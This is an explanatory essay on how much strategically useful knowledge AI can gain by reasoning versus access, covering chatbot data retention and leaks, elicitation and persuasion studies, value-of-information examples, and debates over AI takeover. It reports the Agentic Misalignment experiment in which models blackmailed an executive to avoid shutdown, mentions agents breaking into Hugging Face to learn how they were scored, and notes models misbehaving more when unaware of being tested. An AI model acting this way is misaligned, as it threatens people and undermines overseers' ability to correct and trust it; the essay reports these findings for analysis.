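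Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that AI will change this. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue that "technologies of misdirection are winning" over the technologies of surveillance. Geist developed the argument in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Lin (2025), reviewing the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains its two main reasons. First, sensor data may be wrong or planted, and deciding which data to ignore takes a theory that the data cannot supply. Second, combining more data can take more computing than anyone could do in time. A country that fears for its weapons will also use decoys and jamming, and it can test them on its own forces, which it knows better than the attacker. Karadeniz (2025), in another review, also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine fake images,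 false signals and radar deception.

The argument from deception is stronger than the one from computational difficulty. Lin points out that the computing problem is certain to be intractable only in the worst case, and that an approximate answer may take far less work. An AI much better than people at reasoning might well find such shortcuts, but it could not tell a real launcher from a decoy if both looked the same to all its sensors.

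Others expect better sensors to find the submarines. David Stupples, a British engineering professor, predicted in 2025 that AI and better sensors would make the oceans transparent, by the mid-2030s according to Asia Times. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how a country with a large lead in AI might track submarines. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites would search the top 200 metres of water, and underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. The radar satellites would also track launchers on land. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has been cost, which AI could cut by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. Pimpale's longer article, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that in peacetime most launchers are at known bases, so an attacker might have to find only a few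 submarines.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reviewed these technologies and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Sanchez found that AI processing of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, is the only one that improves detection, and that it does so gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. For submarines, this seems more plausible than Pimpale's forecast, because cheaper satellites would not make a faint wake easier to detect. Pimpale's case is stronger on land, where radar can detect launchers directly, though fairly cheap countermeasures can interfere with it.

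Both sides are arguing about observation. AI could help design the sensors and pick out a submarine's sound from the noise, but better analysis will not find a submarine if no sensor has detected any trace of it. Moving at random does not protect a submarine once a drone is close behind.

### Where randomness stops helping

Randomizing has drawbacks. The guard in the patrol example leaves the more valuable target unguarded one night in four, and a van that carries cash by random routes will often take a longer one. The guarantee also holds only on average, so on any given night the attacker may get lucky and gain 3.

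The draw can also leak. An attacker who always learned where the guard would be could hit the other target every night, gaining 1 on three-quarters of the nights and 3 on the rest, or 1.5 on average. If the guard always protected the more valuable target, the attacker would gain only 1. If the attacker learns the draw on a fraction *f* of nights, the average gain is 0.75(1 + *f*), so this mix is better for the guard than a fixed post only if fewer than a third of the draws leak. An AI that could not predict the guard might still get the draw by breaking into the computer that made it.

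Sometimes all the options are bad, and hiding your choice does not help. Suppose the attacker has two teams and hits both targets every night. The guard now concedes 1.5 on average with the random schedule, but only 1 by standing at the first target every night, which is the best option available.

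## What AI systems learn through access and by asking people

People tell AI systems about their private affairs, so the systems rarely have to guess. OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and the company also serves more than two million businesses, according to CTV News. An accountant who is thinking of leaving her firm may well ask a chatbot how to word the letter, revealing a plan that nobody could deduce from public data.

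### What people type and connect

Private facts turn up even in routine requests. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which users often revealed medical records and payslips. In 2024, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to share, and found identifying details in 48% of the translation requests. People who expect their chats to stay private may reveal more.

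In September 2025, OpenAI researchers and several outside economists reported that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week that summer, so this share came to roughly 340 million messages a week. A month later, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

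ChatGPT can carry such facts from one chat to the next. Depending on the plan and region, it draws on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A user who connects a Google account lets ChatGPT read the mail, calendar entries and files that the account can open. Some users can also have it start a task whenever a certain kind of email arrives. According to OpenAI, the model looks up data through an ordinary connection when a request needs it, because the connection does not index the user's data. Administrators can have a company's shared Google Drive indexed, but each employee can retrieve only the files they already had permission to open.

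An AI assistant on a phone may have access to information the phone's owner never typed. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists call and message logs, contacts, location and the contents of the screen among the data Gemini may collect. This also affects people who have never used a chatbot, because their messages are in other people's inboxes.

### Who keeps the data, and for how long

The company that runs the assistant holds the chats. Connected mail stays with the mail provider, except for whatever ends up in a chat. These are the main rules for personal accounts, from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's notice and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*:

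| Assistant | Ordinary chats | Deleted or temporary chats | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |
| Gemini | 18 months unless the user changes it | 72 hours for temporary chats | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read them |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, without names, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if flagged for misuse |

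Information from a chat often remains after the user deletes it. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation may not remove a saved memory or file that came from it. Google keeps Gemini chats that a reviewer has read even after the user deletes them, though they are no longer linked to the account. In its notice, Google tells users not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors review millions of chats without consent.

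Businesses usually get stricter terms. Anthropic deletes most of what businesses send through its programming interface within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and some customers of both companies have agreements under which nothing is stored.

### Can copies of a model pool what they learn?

Many copies of the same model run at once, each on its own conversation. A user's messages do not change the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so a copy talking to one person cannot draw on what another person is typing to a different copy. The memory feature connects only chats from the same user.

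The company itself is in a better position because it holds all the logs and can train its next model on some of them. OpenAI may do this with chats from personal accounts if the user leaves the relevant setting on. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data by default.

Training is a poor way to pass on one particular fact, however. Feldman notes in *The Collection Fallacy* that models mostly memorise passages that are repeated often or look unusual. A remark that one user made once will therefore probably not be recoverable from the weights, though researchers have extracted real names and phone numbers from a language model's training data. Agents that work for the same company can pool facts much more easily by writing them in a shared file.

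The chance that a secret reaches an AI assistant depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of mentioning it to an assistant in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 5% for five people and 99.996% for a thousand. News of a large round of layoffs will almost certainly reach some company's logs before the announcement, while a plan known to five people probably won't. Even when a secret reaches the logs, it is in one account among a billion, and only someone who can search them all is likely to find it.

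### Leaks and court orders

Outsiders have repeatedly gained access to users' chats with AI systems. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by August 2025 search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, including medical and psychological questions. The same thing happened to Claude users in July 2026. *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026) describes meeting notes and a dashboard apparently made to analyse medical bills. Their owners may not have known that these were public.

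The largest leak involved a smaller company. The app Chat & Ask AI had left its database open, which let an independent researcher read 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Maiberg (2026) in *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach*. Some users had asked the app about suicide.

Courts can also make a company keep chats that its own rules would delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 a judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations indefinitely, including ones users had deleted. The order covered personal accounts, small-team accounts and most API customers. It excluded large-business accounts, university accounts and customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose chats OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New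 York Times' data demands* (2025) says the obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but that the company still holds some data from April to September in a separate system.

The publishers have since obtained many logs. On 5 January 2026, a federal court upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million logs with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. In March, the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Removing names protects users less than it used to, because language models can now cheaply work out who wrote a set of anonymous remarks.

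### A secret in the company mail

Companies increasingly let AI systems read their mail and act on it. Administrators decide which sources the system can open, and labels on documents are supposed to keep it away from the rest. These controls sometimes fail. In January 2026, customers noticed that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error had let it read messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders whatever their label.

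In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues on what a model might do with a secret it came across at work. They put models in charge of email at a fictional company, with the harmless goal of promoting American industry. A model could learn from the emails that the company was abandoning this goal and that an executive called Kyle Johnson planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon. It could also learn that Johnson was having an affair, though nobody suggested using this against him.

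In a first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Johnson that his wife and the board would receive evidence of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers then ran a text-only version many times on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, and in a version adapted for them they used blackmail in 9% and 1% of runs. Some models blackmailed Johnson even when they faced only replacement and the company's plans did not conflict with their goal. Telling models not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail much rarer but did not stop it.

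The setting was very artificial. The researchers had written all the emails, put those about the affair and the shutdown close together in a short inbox, and left the model few other ways to prevent its replacement. They knew of no real case of such behaviour. Some models also suspected a test, but this does not account for the blackmail, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test.

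Later work suggests that much of the blackmail depended on the lack of alternatives. In October 2025 Francesca Gomez reported tests of ten models in which the AI could send urgent objections to an outside reviewer, who was guaranteed to pause the decision and look at it. The average rate of blackmail fell from 38.7% to 1.2%. Anthropic has said that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out that month, has never blackmailed anyone in its version of the test. A perfect score is less reassuring if the model recognises the test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of noticing that it was being evaluated, it misbehaved more often in some of their other scenarios.

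The new training changed what the models did with the secret, but they could still find it. Even a mediocre reasoner could learn of the affair by reading the mail, which held information that no one could have worked out from the company's published accounts.

AI agents may also seek facts that nobody has given them access to. According to the investigation summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 did so mainly to learn how they were being scored.

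### Models on classified networks

Some AI models already run on classified government networks. Feldman reports that Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI trained further on military doctrine and intelligence guides, is in use on American ones. The agency using such a model holds the data, and it must follow rules on how long it keeps records about Americans and who may search them.

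An agency can give a model secret documents in two ways. It can connect the model to a database that the model searches while answering, and the agency can then delete a document or block certain users from reaching it, as in any filing system. It can also train the model further on the documents, which changes the weights and leaves no record inside the model to delete. Guidance from November 2024 applies the old rules on storage and searching to both methods. Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for further training and will push agencies towards commercial models they cannot inspect.

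He is right that nobody can delete a single report from a set of weights. But the rules exist because a model that has memorised part of a report might repeat it to a colleague who was never cleared to read it. Feldman thinks safeguards such as adding noise during training and filtering the model's answers make this risk manageable. Copies of the original model outside the network learn nothing from the reports unless somebody carries the new weights or the documents out.

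### Chatbots that ask questions

An assistant can ask people for personal information instead of waiting for them to volunteer it. Zhan and colleagues recruited 502 people online and told them only that the study was about the experience of using a chatbot. Each person talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three models with four sets of instructions. Ordinary chatbots were not told to ask for anything. Direct chatbots openly asked for personal information throughout the chat, and a third group did so only after giving a useful answer. Sympathetic chatbots also validated people's feelings, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

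More than 90% of people who used a chatbot designed to collect personal information disclosed some, and more than 80% responded to every request. When the researchers asked people to fill in a form to get a more personalised chat, only 24% disclosed any personal information and 6% completed the whole form.

The pushier chatbots collected the most information, but some of it was invented. One user gave a name and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons", and another complained of feeling interrogated. The researchers could check some answers against the recruitment site's records. Of the 40 people they found to have given false details, 33 had talked to a chatbot that asked for personal information directly or right after answering, four to a sympathetic one and three to an ordinary one. People revealed far more to the sympathetic chatbots than to the ordinary ones, though they trusted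 both about equally. Sympathy seems to be the better method for getting true answers.

The largest of the three models also got people to disclose more than the two small ones did. All three are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so these results may understate what a chatbot could do today. But the facts that people disclosed most often were their age, hobbies and country, which few people guard, though a handful of them together may be enough to identify someone. The study shows that a chatbot can easily get people to share what they might tell a friendly stranger, but not that an engineer would tell it how a missile works.

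Deceptive messages have had mixed success. In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues had an AI system look up 101 volunteers and write to some of them. Of those who got an email written entirely by AI, 54% clicked on the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for generic ones. Each group had only about 25 people, so the match between AI and the experts is rough. A year later Heiding and the news agency Reuters tested chatbot-written emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. Someone who clicks must still type in a password or some other secret before the sender learns it.

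### What persuasion shows about getting people to talk

The best evidence on how well AI handles people comes from tests of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. On questions of British policy, AI systems moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

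AI also changed what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Winning arguments doesn't show that the AI would be just as good at elicitation, because the skills differ. The AI won largely through volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. Drawing out a secret requires getting the other person to talk, and presenting many facts is unlikely to help with that.

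Some of the other findings do apply here. Donors rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers, the same qualities that worked for the sympathetic chatbots. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether listeners felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). A chatbot that gives a made-up reason for asking might benefit from this.

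When the researchers went back to the participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had disappeared within about four and a half months. This fading would matter much less for elicitation, because a person needs to give away a secret only once. What a person loses by giving in matters more. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is a trivial sacrifice, whereas someone who reveals a military secret may go to prison. Neither study tested AI on people who knew something important, had been trained to protect it and would suffer for revealing it.

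### Secrets that stay out of reach

The people with the most valuable secrets try hardest to keep them from AI assistants. In 2023 Samsung barred its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after engineers pasted in source code. Governments keep their most sensitive files on separate networks, which is partly why Mulligan expects human spies to remain valuable. A model that serves a billion people may therefore receive a great deal of information about their health but very little about any country's war plans.

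Inside an organisation, an assistant normally sees only what its user may see. To piece together a project divided among ten departments, it would need access through several accounts, and the logs might show it opening files unrelated to its task. These barriers work only as well as people maintain them. Edward Snowden, a contractor who managed computer systems for the NSA, copied a huge number of secret documents before he left in 2013, and an AI agent with a system administrator's permissions could read much faster than he could. The Copilot fault continued for days or weeks after customers reported it.

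Asking people is also unreliable because they lie, misremember and repeat rumours. An answer is weak evidence if the person would have given it whether or not it was true. A system that talks to thousands of employees can compare their stories, which helps unless they all heard the same false one. Sometimes nobody knows the answer. For example, an assistant that questioned every official in East Berlin on the morning before the Wall opened would not have found a plan to open it.

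## How much strategically important knowledge is beyond reasoning

A fact that cannot be derived by reasoning may hardly matter, because there may be a good plan that does not depend on it. How much such facts limit a planner depends on how useful each one is, as well as how many there are.

### What a secret is worth

Suppose a courier can reach a town by either of two roads, and guards are waiting on one of them. Each road is equally likely to be the guarded one. Getting through is worth 100 and getting caught is worth 0. A courier who doesn't know where the guards are can expect 50 on average, and one who does can expect 100. The difference is the value of information, defined as the expected result with the fact minus the expected result without it. If *U*(*a*, *X*) is the worth of taking action *a* when the unknown fact is *X*, then

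value of information = E[max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *X*)] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*, *X*)].

In the first term, the courier learns *X* and then picks the best road, while in the second, the courier has to pick without knowing *X*.

Suppose there is also a third road that is certainly safe but slow, so that arriving by it is worth only 90. A courier who doesn't know where the guards are takes the slow road and gets 90, while one who knows still gets 100. The secret is now worth 10, though it is still one bit and no easier to derive.

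An unreliable tip loses its value even faster. If an informant is right nine times in ten, following the tip gives the courier an expected 90. That is 40 better than guessing between the first two roads but no better than taking the slow road, so the tip is worth nothing when the slow road is available.

### The claim that 80% to 95% is public

Intelligence officers often say that 80% to 95% of intelligence comes from open sources, material that anyone can lawfully obtain. The lower figure goes back at least to April 1947, when Allen Dulles, a wartime spymaster who later ran the CIA, gave a US Senate committee his estimate that open methods would supply over 80% of the information needed to guide national policy.

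The higher figure comes partly from Ellis Zacharias, the deputy head of US naval intelligence during the Second World War. According to a 1954 book by his wartime colleague Ladislas Farago, Zacharias said that 95% of the navy's peacetime intelligence came from public sources, 4% from semi-open ones and 1% from secret agents. The diplomat George Kennan wrote in the New York Times in 1997 that careful study of open material could provide more than 95% of what the United States needed to know.

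These percentages measure different things. Dulles and Kennan estimated how much of the necessary information open sources could supply, while Zacharias estimated how much of the navy's actual intelligence came from open sources. President Truman's 95%, from 1951, was the share of America's own secrets that the press had published. All of these figures seem to be guesses by experienced people. Nye's guesses are more useful because they vary with the question, from 10% secret for the environment to 90% for North Korea.

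In the best-known test, in August 1995, the commission on American intelligence that Nye later addressed asked the CIA and Robert Steele, a former CIA officer who sold open-source research, what each could find out about Burundi over a long weekend. Steele obtained the names of journalists and academics who knew the country, political reports, details of the armed groups, Soviet military maps and commercial satellite images. The CIA had little to offer. But Burundi was a low priority for American spies, and the commission wanted general background, which open sources are best at providing, so the test did not show that open sources could reveal a plan somebody was trying to hide.

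Even an accurate count would not measure how much each fact matters. Suppose the courier has a file of 20 pages. Nineteen come from a public atlas and show where the first two roads run, and the last is an informant's note on where the guards are, so the file is 95% open-source. With the atlas alone the courier can expect 50, and adding the note raises that to 100. Without the atlas, the note would be worth nothing, because the courier could not find either road. The note's contribution depends on what else the courier has, so no single percentage describes it.

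Even a small amount of secret information that reasoning cannot recover can be decisive. In 1962, one U-2 flight settled a question that more than a thousand earlier reports from Cuba had left open. To find out how often this happens, a researcher would have to check many past decisions to see whether secret information improved them. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

The open-source figures also don't measure how much a reasoner could work out alone, because somebody still has to read the newspaper or buy the map. Most public facts are as hard to derive by reasoning as secret ones, but they are much easier to look up.

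### Hayek and local knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described much of the most useful knowledge as "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is neither secret nor scientific. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. The shipper needs to know only that a certain ship has room this week, not any theory that an expert lacks, and that knowledge will be out of date next week.

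Hayek argued against economists who believed a planning board could run an economy efficiently. If the board had all the relevant facts, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". But no single mind has all the facts. Sending them to the board as statistics does not solve this, because statistics lump together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for a decision. Hayek concluded that the board would have to leave many decisions to people on the spot.

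The second half of Hayek's article shows that each person needs little underivable knowledge, even though such knowledge seems enormously important. If tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it. They can make this decision without knowing the cause or most of the other information behind the price. Alchian had a harder task with lithium in 1954, because he wanted to know the reason for the rise.

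Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* distinguishes this private, scattered knowledge from information that others could discover if they made the effort to search for it. AI may move some knowledge from the first group to the second. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it can do this by turning what local people know into data that a company can send to its headquarters. They argue that AI also lets headquarters process far more data.

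They model a headquarters and *N* local managers, such as those of a café chain. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, and a manager working alone could still get a fraction α of the uncoordinated return. Headquarters can process information about only *K* cafés at once. If the cafés are alike and local knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

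λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, a headquarters that can handle only ten of them meets this condition if coordination multiplies returns by more than 12. If AI lets it handle all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. But if the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, the better choice in the model is to leave them in charge of the cafés, as Hayek would have done.

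Companies began centralising decisions like this long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies headquarters used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe how Walmart's central office analyses sales data from its shops and can now know more about local demand than a shopkeeper does.

AI could also spread knowledge in the other direction. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a chain's headquarters has plenty of hard-to-explain knowledge of its own, such as knowledge about marketing and supply, while many of the local routines are already written down in a manual. With AI, a café owner might manage without the chain.

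Both predictions are plausible, and neither requires AI to deduce local facts. Walmart knows what a shop sold this morning because the tills sent it the data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that rare situations with little data will stay difficult for some time, and that some decisions must be made on the spot because signals take time to travel. Their argument weakens Hayek's claim that local knowledge cannot be gathered, but supports his view that somebody has to gather it. It mostly covers people with no strong reason to deceive headquarters, so it is much less useful for predicting how an AI would fare against human rivals or enemies, who do have one.

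### A seller's hidden price

A simple negotiation can test the arguments about AI risk that follow. A buyer wants a boat worth 100 to them and can make one offer. The seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller therefore accepts an offer of *p* with probability *p*/100, and if they accept, the buyer gains 100 − *p*. The buyer's expected gain is *p*(100 − *p*)/100, which reaches its maximum of 25 at *p* = 50.

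A buyer who knew the seller's lowest price would offer exactly that. The price averages 50, so the buyer's expected gain would be 50. Without knowing the price, even a buyer who reasons perfectly can expect to gain at most 25, assuming they have no other information or options. The secret is therefore worth 25, half the informed buyer's expected gain.

### Why sceptics think secrets would slow an AI down

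Sceptics about a sudden AI takeover stress limits of this kind. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of someone who mentions having three siblings but specifies only that one is a brother and another a sister. From that statement alone, even a superintelligence could only give even odds on whether the third is male.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes a similar point about the laws of nature in response to *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Titotal replies that the film would not even show that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle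 breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The apples could also be falling because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, which is a simpler explanation than a planet-sized mass outside the picture. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead spheres and an apparatus shielded from draughts.

Titotal is right that three frames are consistent with too many explanations. Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be one of the AI's hypotheses, not that the AI would know it was true. The same problem arises in his own story, where a civilisation of very clever people studies a message of about four million bits for years and still can't rule out either of two rival explanations.

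Sceptics argue that an AI pursuing a plan that people are trying to stop would need many facts, such as what its opponents know and how they will react, and that collecting these would take time and attract attention. Suppose our buyer questions the seller's friends, and each question has a 5% chance of getting back to the seller. The buyer's chance of staying unnoticed is 90% after two questions and 36% after 20. A seller who hears about the questions can refuse to deal or tell the friends what to answer.

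Opponents also react to what a planner does. A commenter on the article by Heninger and Johnson argues that people who keep monitoring a situation can counteract interference with much less intelligence than it took to plan it. In a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI, one participant argues that an AI could speed up building and testing physical things only a little, however fast it thinks. Another replies that an AI could pay or persuade people to do the physical work. Paying people might get more work done at once, but it wouldn't shorten a three-month test, and more people would be able to reveal the plan.

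The sceptical argument is strongest when a plan fails if the planner gets any fact wrong. If the plan depends on 20 yes-or-no facts and the planner can only guess at each, the chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in a million. But a planner can choose which plan to follow, and a sensible one would avoid a plan that depends on so many guesses.

### Plans that do not need the secret

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They answer the point about slow experiments in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website. They concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, and compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip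 to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. But they think the constraint is much weaker than it seems, because thinking can often replace an experiment.

First, the answer may already be in the data. Einstein's theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before, so careful people had good reason to believe it without waiting for a new test. Titotal uses the same measurements as an example of what a webcam cannot provide. Both points are right, because Einstein found the theory by reasoning from data that astronomers had spent generations collecting with telescopes.

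Our buyer might look at what owners of similar boats had accepted and refused, and conclude that this seller's lowest price is between 40 and 60. The best offer is then 60, which the seller is sure to accept, and the buyer gains 40. Knowing the exact price would still give an average gain of 50, so the secret is now worth 10 instead of 25.

An offer of 60 also illustrates their most important reply, that a planner can sometimes build something that works whichever possibility turns out to be true. Their example is GPS satellites, which engineers set up to keep time with or without Einstein's correction. This approach works well when the possibilities are few or close together. But if the seller's price could be anything up to 100, only an offer of 100 would be sure to succeed, and it would leave the buyer with no gain.

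Finding another seller can help even more. Suppose someone else advertises an equally good boat at a fixed price of 55, and the buyer again knows only that the first seller's price is somewhere from 0 to 100. The buyer can make the first seller a low offer and buy the other boat if it fails. The expected gain is now

(100 − *p*)(*p* + 45)/100,

which is highest at an offer of 27.5, where it is 52.6. This is more than the 50 that a buyer who knew the secret could expect without a second seller. Knowing the first seller's price would raise the gain only to 60.1, so the secret is worth about 7.6.

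| What the buyer has | Expected gain without the secret | Expected gain with it | Value of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, price between 0 and 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| One seller, price between 40 and 60 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| One seller, price between 0 and 100, and another boat at 55 | 52.6 | 60.1 | 7.6 |

A buyer with several sellers can also get them to reveal their prices. The buyer asks for sealed bids and promises to buy from the lowest bidder at the second-lowest bid. A seller's bid then affects whether they win but not what they are paid, so each does best by bidding their true lowest price. With three sellers whose prices are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the buyer pays 50 on average and gains 50, without knowing any seller's price in advance.

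Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a good planner can often avoid needing a secret or get it another way. But most of their examples are about nature, where a physicist can repeat a measurement without anyone trying to mislead her. A buyer who wants to learn a seller's lowest price can make a series of offers, starting at 10 and going up by 10 each time. A naive seller will accept the first offer that is high enough, but a shrewd one will notice the pattern and wait for a higher offer.

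Some goals also require learning the secret itself. A search party looking for a lost child may find other ways to search, but it cannot succeed without finding out where the child is.

### Will missing data stop an intelligence explosion?

A related dispute is whether AI systems could get enough data to improve themselves and take over most jobs. In a post on the forum LessWrong, bturtel argues that learning things no human knows requires testing new strategies in the real world. A commenter replies that existing data almost certainly contain patterns nobody has noticed.

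Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses the objection in more detail as it applies to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems in a data centre improve AI software faster and faster. Forethought identifies two data problems that would slow this down. When AI invents new techniques, it will not have millions of human-written explanations and examples of them to learn from. And once it is better than human experts, their work can no longer supply better training examples, so it has to create its own.

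Forethought argues that these data problems would lengthen every step by roughly the same proportion, so the steps would still get shorter. For example, if successive improvements would otherwise take 12 months, then six, then three and so on, the whole series would take two years. If each took 50% longer, the series would take three years and would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if the data problems more than doubled the total time. The argument depends on the percentage delay staying about the same from step to step. If each new technique were harder to learn without human examples than the last, the steps might stop getting shorter.

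To do most jobs, AI would also need data about them. Forethought expects future systems to learn from about as little experience as people do. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would produce more than 300 years of experience in four months. Many companies would refuse to share such data because their rivals might benefit. Forethought thinks that AI developers could offer them a very high price, or train a model that only the company providing the data could use. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion, though company bosses, staff or the law might delay this.

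The argument seems reasonable for skills, because watching one accountant helps an AI do another accountant's job. It works less well for individual secrets. Recordings of thousands of boat sales could teach an AI how to bargain and what range of prices to expect, but they would not contain the lowest price a new seller would accept.

Paying for the data doesn't solve this either. If the buyer knew the lowest price the seller would accept and offered exactly that, the buyer's expected gain would rise by 25 and the seller's would fall by only 12.5, because some sales that would otherwise have fallen through would take place. In principle, the buyer could pay the seller enough for this information to leave both better off. But the seller would have an incentive to overstate the price, and the buyer couldn't check it.

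### Adapting as events unfold

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, Kaj Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility. But he expects a capable AI to beat people the way strong chess players win, by responding better to each new position rather than working out the whole game before the first move. He adds that a limit on prediction matters little if humans are still far below it.

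Sotala supports this with research on human experts. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experts perform well, such as weather forecasting and livestock judging, and others in which they perform badly, such as court judging and intelligence analysis. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, whereas intelligence analysts often never do. Sotala thinks an AI could get much of the feedback it needs from existing records, including the huge amount of human conversation online.

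Records can give poor feedback about secrets, though. A boat's sale price shows only that the seller would accept that much, and the seller might have taken far less. An AI could read a million such prices without learning any seller's lowest price. Refused offers would help it estimate the range, but people are less likely to record them.

Another of Sotala's examples shows both the strength and the weakness of his argument. When Poland began its move to a market economy, a professor predicted what would happen fairly well using three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange). But unemployment rose more slowly than he expected, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had said it would be. Sotala points out that the next version of the model could include the government's caution. An adaptive planner improves in this way, but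 the professor learned about that caution only by seeing what the government did. At the start, even the ministers may not have known how cautious they would be.

Sotala also relies on the report that superforecasters beat analysts with access to secrets, which is weaker evidence than it seems. AI has since roughly matched the best human forecasters, which supports his view that machines can get better at prediction. Neither result shows how well an AI would do against people who hide their plans and change them in response to its actions.

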